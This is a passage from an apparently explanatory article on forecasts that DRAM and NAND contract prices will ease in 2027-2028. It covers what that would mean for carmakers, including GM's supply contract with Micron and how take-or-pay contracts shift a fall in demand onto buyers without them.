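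TrendForce forecasts that contract prices for all DRAM products would start to fall in the first quarter of 2028 if growth in server shipments slowed while supply kept increasing, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts this forecast with the manufacturers' view. The research firm GlobalData also expects prices to stay high until significant new capacity opens in 2027 and 2028, according to Just Auto.

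Buyers gain if people believe TrendForce's forecast. A carmaker that expects prices to fall in 2028 can refuse a high floor price or ask for a shorter contract. If enough customers do this and use up their inventories, prices could fall sooner. TrendForce sells its research to both buyers and sellers, so its interest in either outcome is less obvious than Micron's or SK Hynix's.

TrendForce's forecast seems the more likely one for 2027, since price increases had already slowed sharply by the end of 2026 and some large customers were buying less. The outlook for 2028 is much less certain because it depends on cloud companies' spending plans, which can change faster than chipmakers can build factories.

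### When carmakers would notice

Flash should become cheaper before DRAM. TrendForce expects NAND flash contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling from the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). This would reduce the cost of storing maps and recordings, but DRAM, the car's working memory, would stay expensive. Prices of the specialised flash used in cars may move differently.

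A fall in DRAM prices would reach carmakers at different times, just as the increase did. If GM's contract with Micron has the usual three-year term, it will run until about the middle of 2029. If the contract price follows the market, GM would benefit from lower prices in 2028, but only down to any minimum price set in the contract.

Long contracts could also make prices less stable for buyers without them. Suppose take-or-pay contracts cover half of all memory and total demand falls by 10%. Customers with these contracts still have to pay for their full volume, so almost all of the reduction falls on the other half of the market, where demand drops by about 20%. A carmaker without a contract might then be able to buy memory at a low price, but it would have had the least protection during the shortage.

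Even a steep fall in price would leave DRAM expensive by 2025 standards. Based on TrendForce's figures, conventional DRAM will cost roughly four to six times as much at the end of 2027 as it did in the fourth quarter of 2025. The price would then have to fall by about 76% to 83% to return to its earlier level.
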